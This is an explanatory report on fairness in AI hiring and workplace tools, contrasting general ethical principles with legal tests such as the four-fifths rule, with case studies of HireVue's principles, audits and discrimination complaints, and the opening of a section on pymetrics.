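# Fairness Rules for AI in Hiring and Workplace Decisions, and How They Differ from General Ethical Principles

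## What a principle of fairness leaves open

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to target job advertisements, sort applications, score recorded interviews and rank candidates. Many also use software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss their existing workers, a practice that researchers call algorithmic management. These decisions usually involve both a vendor, which builds or supplies the tool, and a deployer, which uses it and is in most cases the employer.

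Governments, companies and professional bodies have published well over a hundred documents saying that AI should be fair, or something close to it. Such a statement is an ethical principle, which expresses a general value without specifying a test, who is responsible or any consequences. A fairness-specific framework is a set of rules that specify what counts as unfair in a given kind of decision, how to detect it, who must act and what the consequences are.

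A principle can become a framework in many ways. Some companies wrote their own principles, and one vendor held its models to a statistical limit. New York City required bias audits, which test a tool's outcomes or design for differences between groups. A rejected applicant sued a software supplier. Colorado enacted a duty of care and then repealed it, and the European Union (EU) put hiring software under product regulation and gave platform workers procedural rights against automated management. Many of these schemes also rely on human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change the decision examines the AI output. All of them face the difficulty that "fair" has several meanings, some of which are mathematically incompatible.

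### What the guidelines agree on

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. Fairness appears in the second of its five principles, which calls on everyone who builds or runs AI systems to respect a long list of values, including non-discrimination, equality, dignity, privacy, "diversity, fairness, social justice, and internationally recognised labour rights". The text does not define fairness. A later principle makes the same people accountable for respecting these values, according to their roles and the context, and includes harmful bias among the risks they should manage. OECD recommendations are not legally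 binding. The organisation describes them as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them issued after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies wrote 18. Of eleven values, transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by "justice and fairness" in 68. No value appeared in all 84.

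It is easy to read too much into the figure of 68, because Jobin and colleagues counted a family of words that included consistency, inclusion, accessibility, non-bias, reversibility and redress. A document could count towards the total by supporting either wider access to datasets or a right to appeal. Private companies wrote much more readily about fairness and unwanted bias than about discrimination, which is the word with legal consequences. The proposed remedies also varied widely. Data protection offices tended to favour audits, while other issuers suggested technical standards, public information, rights of appeal or a more diverse workforce. It remained unclear who should enforce any of this.

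The number of guidelines kept growing, and an inventory by AlgorithmWatch had reached 173 by January 2024 (Yilma, 2025, *From Principles to Process*).

### Whether principles do anything

The best-known case against relying on such documents is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Writers on AI ethics had borrowed their approach from medicine, where a few principles (do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's choices, be just) have shaped practice for decades. Mittelstadt argues that the principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions, four of which AI development lacks.

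Doctors face commercial pressure, but they share an aim with their patients and owe them fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put a client's interests first. AI companies owe such duties to their shareholders. This difference is fairly stark in hiring, where the vendor's customer is the employer, and the applicant, who is harmed by a wrong rejection, may never learn the vendor's name. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to specific new duties, as the experiments of Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. Clinicians can rely on ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents to turn "avoid harm" into practical guidance, and Mittelstadt found nothing in AI development with a similar record. A negligent doctor can also lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer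 expelled from a professional association can keep working.

Mittelstadt supports part of the argument with a meta-analysis of research on professional conduct, in which the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. This evidence comes from workplaces in general, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy, though it is hard to think of a reason they would be an exception.

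Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", one whose meaning depends on a person's political and philosophical beliefs. Two firms can sign the same principle in good faith and build incompatible systems. On this view, the agreement that surveys keep finding is a compromise on wording, and the disagreement appears only when somebody has to write a specification. Meanwhile, the declarations give lawmakers a reason to hold off on regulation.

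According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now agree that the focus on high-level principles was at best insufficient, a view close to Mittelstadt's.

A decent reply to the complaint that principles fail to decide cases is that they are not meant to be rules. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) compares them to a constitution, which gives a general orientation and leaves particular communities to work out standards and rules. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a practical version of this, in which a company's internal auditors take its declared principles as a "North Star" and check each product against them before release. Yilma describes such principles as a "temporary way station" on the road to law. In the EU, the expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the AI Act came into force in 2024.

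The history gives weaker support than it appears to. The OECD reports that the EU, the United States and the United Nations, among others, use its definition of an AI system in their laws and guidance. That is real influence, but a definition of AI does not help anyone decide whether rejecting a job applicant was fair. Yilma also points out that in much of the world no binding AI law has followed the principles.

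The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that somebody has to turn the principle into rules, but they disagree about whether anybody will do so without being forced to. Mittelstadt was also writing about AI in general. Employment, unusually, had anti-discrimination law and methods for testing selection procedures long before the software arrived, so two of the four gaps, methods and accountability, are narrower here than elsewhere.

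### Six questions for a claim of fairness

Suppose an employer publishes the sentence "our hiring AI treats people fairly". Before anyone could check it, they would need answers to six questions.

1. *Whom does the rule protect?* A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For US employment, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, list race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, genetic information and age from 40 upwards, among others. The employer's sentence has only "people". It might be about women compared with men, or about Black women over 40, or about each applicant taken singly.

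2. *What must somebody measure?* One candidate is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects or the tool recommends. Another is the rate of mistakes. Or the employer may have had courteous treatment in mind, which is no rate at all.

3. *Over which decisions?* This matters more than it seems to. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer runs three screens in a row, and a group's impact ratio is 0.85 at each of them, the ratio over the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. Each screen looks tolerable and the sequence does not.

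4. *Against what threshold?* Exact equality is one possibility, and some permitted gap is another. Strohmeier, Becker and Scheer-Weller (2025), in *Beyond aversion*, argue for a third kind of benchmark, the best available alternative, which in practice mostly means human recruiters. A tool could beat the recruiters and still leave a wide gap between groups.

5. *Who is responsible?* Strohmeier and colleagues sketch how blame travels: the recruiter points to the managers who approved the system, the managers to the vendor, and the vendor to its developers.

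6. *What follows a failure?* Possibly nothing. Possibly a retrained model, a fine, or compensation for people who lost a job they should have had.

The sentence settles none of these. It could be sincere, and even true on some reading, but no result an outsider might obtain would contradict it. Yilma draws a related contrast from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a right grounds a duty that somebody owes, whereas a principle leaves open who must act and what they must do.

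Researchers who build hiring tools often leave the same gaps. Strohmeier and colleagues reviewed 126 published designs for automated personnel decisions and graded how thoroughly each was evaluated against nine principles, on a scale from neglect to confirmation on a representative sample. The most common grade was the highest for accuracy but the lowest, neglect, for fairness, and no publication addressed accountability. The reviewers found open ethical problems in 27 publications, such as using age, gender, nationality or religion as an input, or military service, which can reveal gender. Only 12 of the 126 designs were working applications, so the findings concern academic practice and may not apply to commercial products.

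### Two kinds of discrimination

Anti-discrimination law answers several of the six questions. In the United States, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress amended in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. American lawyers distinguish two ways of violating Title VII.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A program that marks down applicants for being women would be a clear example. European lawyers call this direct discrimination.

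Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of an employer that ranks all applicants by how long a model expects them to stay. The model has no field for sex and applies the same formula to everyone. But if women left the firm sooner in the past, for whatever reason, they will rank lower, even if nobody intended it.

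Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does little to prevent discrimination. Amazon abandoned a candidate-rating tool that gave lower scores to women's résumés. Mujtaba and Mahapatra explain that the model had no gender field but could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-female college.

An employer whose practice produces a disparity can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses may well select one group at a lower rate than another, but it will have little trouble justifying the licence. The employer with the tenure model would have a harder time, because it would need evidence that tenure matters for this job and that the model predicts it. Testing specialists call gathering such evidence validation. Even if the defence succeeds, an applicant can win by showing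 that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity.

Disparate impact analysis considers both the ratio of selection rates between groups and the employer's justification for the practice that produced it. Audits and dashboards mostly report the ratio. An employer with a bad ratio may be acting lawfully if it can justify the practice. A good ratio is also no evidence that the tool measures anything useful about the applicants.

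### The four-fifths rule

The number has a customary threshold. In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures: the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission, as the law firm NT Lakis recounts. Under the Guidelines, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of adverse impact, the measured disparity in selection rates that can support a disparate impact claim. An employer whose procedure has adverse impact must then carry out a validation study to show that the procedure is job-related, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. (The whole approach is now in dispute: in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the Guidelines' reading of Title VII unconstitutional, former agency leaders answered, in the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, that Supreme Court precedent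 points the other way, and the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.)

Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

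The rule is easy to apply, which probably explains why it has lasted so long. Its weakness is that the ratio doesn't reflect the number of applicants. Suppose an employer selects 7 of 20 applicants from one group and 10 of 20 from another. The selection rates are 35% and 50%, and their ratio is 0.7. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the selection tool is suspect under the rule. If the employer had selected one more person from the first group, its rate would have been 40% and the ratio exactly 0.8, making the tool acceptable.

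Statisticians deal with this by asking how often a gap of that size would turn up by luck if the tool really treated the groups alike. The usual device is the two-sample z-test, which divides the gap between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for all applicants combined (42.5% in this example). By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

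With 20 people per group, the gap is 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.156, so z is about 0.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in three. With 200 people per group, the rates and the ratio are the same, but the denominator shrinks to about 0.049 and z rises to 3.03. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in 400. Both employers get the same result under the four-fifths rule, even though the evidence against the second is far stronger.

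The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. Suppose a large employer selects 45% of one group and 50% of another, with 2,000 applicants in each. The ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, and z is about 3.2. The gap is almost certainly real, but statistics cannot determine whether it is big enough to matter. The ratio also depends on whether one compares pass rates or rejection rates. Pass rates of 90% and 98% give a ratio of 0.92, while the matching rejection rates, 10% and 2%, differ by a factor of five.

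The Guidelines allow for some of this. They permit disregarding a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and acting on a smaller gap that is both statistically and practically significant. In everyday use, people tend to apply the 0.8 threshold without these qualifications.

### Measures that cannot all hold

More fundamentally, the selection rate doesn't measure whether the people selected could do the job, and taking that into account makes fairness harder to assess.

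Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A tool that selects every qualified applicant and nobody else makes no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 0.6.

An employer has two simple ways to reach 0.8. It can select ten more people from group B, all of whom are assumed to be unqualified, or select fewer from group A and turn away qualified people.

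| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Qualified applicants selected (A / B) | Selected people who are qualified (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Ten more from B | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |
| Thirteen fewer from A | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | 74% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The columns correspond to three measures of fairness. Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require an impact ratio of 1; the four-fifths rule is a relaxed version. Equal true positive rates, or equal opportunity, require that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in either group. Equal precision requires that the people selected are equally likely to be qualified in either group. Perfect selection satisfies equal opportunity and equal precision but not demographic parity. Selecting ten more people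 from B violates equal precision, since a quarter of the 40 selected are unqualified. Selecting only 37 people from A violates equal opportunity, since it rejects 13 qualified people from A.

No cleverer tool would escape this. Write $q$ for the share of a group that is qualified, $s$ for its selection rate, $t$ for its true positive rate and $v$ for its precision. The people who are both qualified and selected make up a fraction $q \times t$ of the group. They also make up a fraction $s \times v$ of it. So, for every group and every method of selection,

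$$s \times v = q \times t$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and the same $v$, the ratio of their selection rates must equal the ratio of their shares of qualified people, which here is 30 to 50. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants, or if the tool is useless because it never selects a qualified person.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness usually state the impossibility result in terms of errors. When groups differ in their share of qualified people, a tool cannot have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified applicants it selects) unless it never selects an unqualified person. For example, a tool might select 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and 80% of the people it selects from each group might be qualified. If it selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people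 from group A, and 24 qualified and 6 unqualified people from group B, an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of selection in group A but under 9% in group B. Some applicants will therefore have accurate figures to support a complaint, whichever measure a rule-maker leaves out.

Choosing between measures therefore means choosing who should bear the errors, which is not a mathematical question. The law restricts how an employer may act on that choice. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that wanted the ten extra people from group B would have to change the test for everybody, because lowering the cut-off for group B alone would be disparate treatment, even if the aim was to reduce disparate impact.

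So far, this section has assumed that an employer's data show who is qualified. The data contain only stand-ins, such as a supervisor's rating, a past hiring decision or length of service, and Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe how each can import a bias. Human raters pass on their own prejudices in the labels they assign. Even a target that seems reasonable, such as tenure, can disadvantage women because of how long women stayed in the past. If the ratings behind the table had wrongly marked down ten capable people in group B, then 40 members of that group were actually qualified. If those ten were also the extra ten whom the employer selected in the second row, that row has no errors, and the first row, which seemed to have none, rejected ten people who could do the job. The figures in the table would be the same either way. To tell the difference, somebody has to examine how the employer defined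 good work, which is much closer to traditional validation than to applying a fairness metric.

### Fair outcomes, fair procedure, fair treatment

Rates and ratios also describe only one of the things people at work mean by fairness. Organisational psychologists have studied the subject for decades under the name of organisational justice theory, which *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) applies to AI. The theory separates distributive fairness (who gets what), procedural fairness (how the organisation reached the decision) and interactional fairness (how it treated the person along the way, including whether it was respectful and gave honest explanations).

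Robert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who believes her employer underpays her. Whether her pay matches her work, and what colleagues get for the same work, is a distributive matter. Whether she has a proper way to appeal is procedural. If her manager becomes rude after she appeals, that is an interactional wrong, even if she wins the raise. The theory is fairly specific about procedure. A fair process is consistent across people and over time, lets those affected be heard, uses accurate information and allows for correction. A dismissed worker who can appeal to a third party has a fairer procedure than one who can appeal only to the supervisor who dismissed them.

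The four-fifths rule, the z-test and all three measures in the table are distributive. An automated screen could have an impact ratio of exactly 1 even if it judged every rejected applicant on someone else's file, gave them no reason and left them no one to contact. Those applicants would be right to call this unfair, but a bias audit of selection rates would not detect it.

Research has had the same emphasis. Of 25 papers on designing fair AI for organisations that Robert and colleagues reviewed, 18 dealt with distributive fairness. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) screened 389 publications and mapped the 212 most relevant, from computer science, management, social science and law. They found that scholars in different disciplines exchanged little and that technical knowledge was increasingly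 dominant. In their view, presenting AI as the remedy for biased individual recruiters draws attention away from inequalities built into how organisations work. The four authors are social scientists and openly acknowledge that they read the literature from that perspective.

Robert and colleagues also searched the design literature for work on redressing unfairness after someone has established it. Their theory includes restorative justice, such as back pay for the underpaid woman, and retributive justice, which punishes whoever was responsible. They found little on either.

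## HireVue's ethical principles and the complaints against its video interviews

HireVue, a company in Utah, sells software that lets employers interview applicants by video with no interviewer present. It published ethical principles for its AI in February 2019, three months before ministers adopted the OECD's principles. Campaign groups have since filed two complaints about its interviews. The first relied partly on general principles of AI ethics, and the second on discrimination law. In the years between the complaints, HireVue stopped scoring applicants' faces and paid an outside firm to audit one of its products.

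### How the software scored an interview

Applicants watch recorded questions, get a set time to prepare, and record their answers on camera. The employer's staff can watch the recordings themselves or have HireVue's software score them. Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that only about 20% of customers used the scoring in January 2021.

In October 2019 the *Washington Post* reported that HireVue's system analysed applicants' facial movements, word choice and speaking voice to produce an "employability" score (quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*). HireVue said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score, according to *In re HireVue*, a case page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group.

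HireVue's later method used only the words in applicants' answers. HireVue (2022) describes three steps. Software from Rev.AI transcribes the recording. A language model, which HireVue adapted from one published by Google researchers, turns the transcript into numbers. A statistical formula converts those numbers into a score for each competency the job requires. Any errors in the transcript carry through to the later steps. HireVue trained the system on more than 125,000 ratings that its own interviewers had given to over 30,000 earlier answers. A high score therefore means that one of those interviewers would probably have rated the answer highly.

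### Five principles and an advisory board

On February 5, 2019, HireVue (2019) announced an expert advisory board and five principles: to benefit society, promote diversity and fairness, help people make better decisions, protect privacy, and "validate and test continuously". The board's first four members were a computer scientist known for his work on algorithmic bias, a privacy lawyer, a management professor who had led the main society of industrial psychologists, and HireVue's own former chief data scientist. HireVue consulted them on the principles and said their job was to guide and advise the company, but did not say that they could delay or veto a product.

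The full text of HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* (2019) is more specific than the OECD's principles. HireVue commits to preventing bias "against any group or individual" and to testing every algorithm before use. Its staff look for adverse impact in each model, remove the data that contribute to it if the loss of accuracy is small, and then retrain and retest the model. HireVue says its aim is equal opportunity regardless of "gender, ethnicity, age, or disability status", but the bias tests it describes cover only age, gender and ethnicity.

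HireVue's principles page is dated 2019 and labeled "Version: 1.0", yet it describes models "analyzing only the content of a response". That cannot be right for 2019, when HireVue was scoring faces. The company presumably rewrote the text later without changing the version number, which it could do because no one else had a say in the document.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 6, 2019, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that HireVue had engaged in deceptive and unfair trade practices, which the FTC Act prohibits.

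The deception claim concerned what HireVue told applicants, so it required no theory of AI ethics. The company said that it did not use facial recognition technology "for identity recognition purposes". The FTC's definition of that technology includes analysing facial geometry to predict emotions or expressions, and HireVue was scoring expressions. But the company could have answered that it had only denied using the technology to identify people.

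A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities and had no way to opt out. It also argued that HireVue had violated the OECD principles, because applicants could neither understand nor challenge its secret algorithms and nobody could hold the company accountable for them. The United States had endorsed these principles, so EPIC called them "established public policies", which the FTC can consider when it judges unfairness.

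EPIC's case page also lists the OECD's fairness principle among those violated, but the complaint relied little on it. EPIC raised bias under another document, the Universal Guidelines for AI, and alleged that HireVue had not established that its assessments were unbiased. Because this allegation was about missing proof, EPIC did not have to specify which groups or what size of gap it meant.

EPIC's argument from ethical principles had little legal force. Like the OECD's recommendation, the 12 Universal Guidelines are not binding, and the United States has not adopted them into law, as Workforce Bulletin's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* points out. The provision of the FTC Act that EPIC cited lets the agency consider public policies as supporting evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it, so EPIC would still have had to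 prove the injury.

There is no public record that the FTC acted. EPIC lists no investigation, settlement or order on its case page, but FTC inquiries are usually confidential, so staff may have looked into the matter. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes an entry, *Bias, AI ethics and the HireVue approach*, that reproduces HireVue's own principles.

An Illinois law regulates the collection of biometric data, including facial geometry. The plaintiffs in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* alleged that the company collected such data to assess expressions, a claim that did not depend on whether its scores were fair. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) describes a settlement under that law for Illinois residents who completed a HireVue interview between January 2017 and June 2026, with estimated payments of $150 per claimant.

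### The end of facial analysis

HireVue announced on January 12, 2021, that it had stopped building visual analysis into new assessments early in 2020. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, dates the change to March 2020. HireVue removed facial analysis from older models only when they came up for annual review, so some applicants' faces probably still affected their scores in December 2020.

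EPIC (2021) linked the decision to stop analyzing faces to its complaint. HireVue said that language analysis had improved so much that faces no longer added significant value. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that this was not worth it given people's concerns about bias. So public criticism mattered, but HireVue also lost little predictive power by dropping the feature.

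It is odd that expressions could make up as much as 30% of a score and contribute so little. The two figures measure different things. If applicants who smile a lot also tend to use cheerful words, a model can give weight to the smile and predict almost nothing that the words would not have predicted anyway. HireVue's promise to test continuously deserves some credit here, because the company's own research supported the removal. But HireVue did not report whether facial scoring had disadvantaged any group, and it announced no reassessment of the applicants whom older models had rejected. (The EU has since banned most emotion recognition at work.)

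### What the auditors examined

HireVue announced the change together with an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020 and dated its report December 15.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of ready-made assessments for students and other early-career applicants. The software scored eight competencies, such as adaptability and dependability, from recorded answers and games. The employer then invited the highest-ranked applicants to an in-person interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest. ORCAA did not cover custom assessments, which predict an outcome the employer chooses, such as sales or tenure.

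ORCAA worked mostly through structured conversations, asking HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail. It mapped their concerns on a grid, agreed with HireVue which were most serious, and helped draw up a list of remedies. It also reviewed HireVue's documentation. It did not examine the code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access.

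ORCAA's report explains HireVue's bias test in far more detail than the principles do. When a sample has at least 400 people, with at least 50 in each group, HireVue treats an impact ratio above 0.8 as showing no practically significant adverse impact. It also runs a z-test at the 5% level. HireVue will not release an assessment that shows both practical and statistical evidence of adverse impact. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, it advises employers not to use the assessment to reject people. This is a better test than the four-fifths rule alone, and HireVue already had it before the audit. The test came from the 1978 Guidelines and professional testing standards, which suggests that existing law did more than the principles to make "fairness" specific.

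The conversations revealed a problem that a check of pass rates could have missed. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and the proportion differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue decided that its training data contained enough short answers to score them accurately, and began scoring them by algorithm. This closed the gap between groups in how often candidates went to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not publish the scores that minority candidates then received for these answers, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

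ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but warned that the case it had audited was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion in its press release and called the assessment "a representative use case".

Critics accused HireVue of turning a narrow review into publicity. The company replied that it had published the report and that its release specified what ORCAA had audited. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction over "representative". VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement before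 they could see the report.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* makes the more serious objection that ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not analyse its data independently. Brookings suggests that under clear professional standards the exercise might count only as a case study or review, though it was still slightly more transparent than a purely private one. ORCAA acknowledged that it had taken HireVue's word on whether the remedies were in place. In April 2021 HireVue (2021) released a second audit, in which Landers Workforce Science examined the company's use of industrial psychology and reported no critical weaknesses.

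According to ORCAA's report, HireVue often had no data on disability, had only begun to study the effect of accents, and was still planning to tell candidates to ask employers about accommodations before they started. These three unfinished items proved relevant later.

### A deaf applicant at Intuit

On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the legal organisation Public Justice and others filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a Pawnee and Deaf woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives her account, which both companies dispute.

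D.K. had worked for Intuit in every tax season since late 2019 and had earned a bonus each year. In her first year, an automated system that checked whether staff followed their scripts gave her low marks because it did not recognize her speech correctly. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat without changing the system. She later led a team of about 400. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

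In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit's invitation to a HireVue interview, dated June 21, included an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations. D.K. asked for captions typed live by a professional. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but when she began the interview, she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her on August 13. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening", advice she called "deeply offensive" in an account published by the ACLU of Florida.

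The complaint makes claims under three statutes. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), it alleges that the companies failed to accommodate D.K., used a test that tends to screen out deaf people, and measured her deafness instead of her skills. Under Title VII, it alleges that HireVue's technology has a disparate impact by race. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act covers both disability and race, and the complaint also accuses HireVue of aiding and abetting Intuit under that law.

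Some of the evidence is indirect. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard of hearing speakers, but it gives no error rate for HireVue's software. D.K. believed, based on the return address and generic wording, that HireVue's software had generated the feedback.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the claim that an algorithm misjudged D.K.'s speech fails. That would not affect the claim about captions, because she needed to understand the questions whether a person or a program assessed her answers.

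### One applicant and a group rate

A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or an application process that gives a qualified disabled person an equal chance. The ADA requires employers to provide one unless it would cause them undue hardship.

Comparing pass rates for broad groups is a poor way to find out whether an interview disadvantages deaf applicants. Suppose 1,000 people without disabilities apply for a job and 500 pass the interview. Another 100 applicants have disabilities, including ten who are deaf. None of the deaf applicants pass, but 45 of the other 90 do. The pass rate is 50% for applicants without disabilities and 45% for those with them, so the impact ratio is 0.9 and the interview satisfies the four-fifths rule. An auditor who looked at deaf applicants separately would get a ratio of zero. Under HireVue's measure of practical significance, even that result would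 be inconclusive, because the group has fewer than 50 people. In most cases nobody could do the calculation, because employers rarely collect the data.

An employer also has to do different things under the two approaches. A comparison of rates normally assumes that everyone took the same test, whereas accommodation means changing the test before the interview to meet one person's needs. Even if other deaf applicants had passed, D.K. might still have been unable to follow her questions.

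Captions would have solved only part of the problem that the ACLU alleges, because they would have helped D.K. understand the interviewer without improving the software's analysis of her answers. She might also have needed a human assessor or a different format. She knew how to ask for an accommodation only because she already worked at Intuit, and she was afraid to ask the company to waive the interview. Applicants usually have to request an accommodation, so they have to guess what the tool will get wrong and risk annoying the employer.

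The ADA's rule on screening out covers some of this gap. It bars a test that screens out even one person because of a disability, unless the employer can justify the test much as it would under Title VII. Statistics can help prove such a claim, but the rule does not require a minimum number of deaf applicants.

| | HireVue's principles | D.K.'s disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | "Any group or individual" | A qualified applicant with a disability |
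| What is measured? | "Bias", with tests by age, gender and ethnicity | Whether she could follow the questions, and whether the test measured her skills |
| Over which decisions? | All uses of HireVue's algorithms | One application for promotion in 2024 |
| Against what threshold? | None in the principles; HireVue's separate test uses 0.8 and the 5% level | Reasonable accommodation, short of undue hardship; job-relatedness and business necessity for a test that screens her out |
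| Who is responsible? | HireVue, by its own undertaking | Intuit, and HireVue if the law treats it as an employment agency or Intuit's agent |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing stated, though HireVue gives an email address for questions | Investigation, then a possible settlement or lawsuit, with remedies such as back pay |

HireVue still states its commitments in much the same words. Its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) cites the advisory board and repeats the 2019 description of ethical AI development as one of its "core values". HireVue launched a voice-based AI Interviewer in June 2026 (Hirevue, 2026), so the accuracy of speech recognition for people like D.K. remains important.

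As of early December 2026, her case had no public outcome, and Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* lists none. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination in early 2025, though the statutes did not change. Her race claim depends on disparate impact, which the agency is moving away from, but her accommodation claim does not. The EEOC was still pursuing such claims in October 2026, when it accused UPS of failing to accommodate a deaf applicant who needed an interpreter (Romero, 2026, *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*).

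The ACLU has also made the argument about screening out applicants against another vendor. On October 6, 2026, it announced a complaint to California's Civil Rights Department about Emotify, a test made by Criteria Corporation (ACLU, 2026). Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, a task that the ACLU says closely resembles clinical tests for autism.

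## pymetrics: a vendor's fairness test and what outside researchers found

pymetrics, a New York company that started in 2013, sold employers a hiring test made of short online games. It promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, the guideline that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. HireVue also used that limit, but it advertised its general principles, whereas pymetrics advertised the limit.

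Two outside teams have checked that promise. In 2020, computer scientists paid by pymetrics confirmed that its code did what the company said. In 2026, a second team analysed 4.2 million applications and found dozens of jobs in which Black or Asian applicants fell below the limit. Both results are probably correct, because the first team examined a test that pymetrics ran on people from its database before releasing a model, while the second examined the people who then applied.

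### From game play to a recommendation

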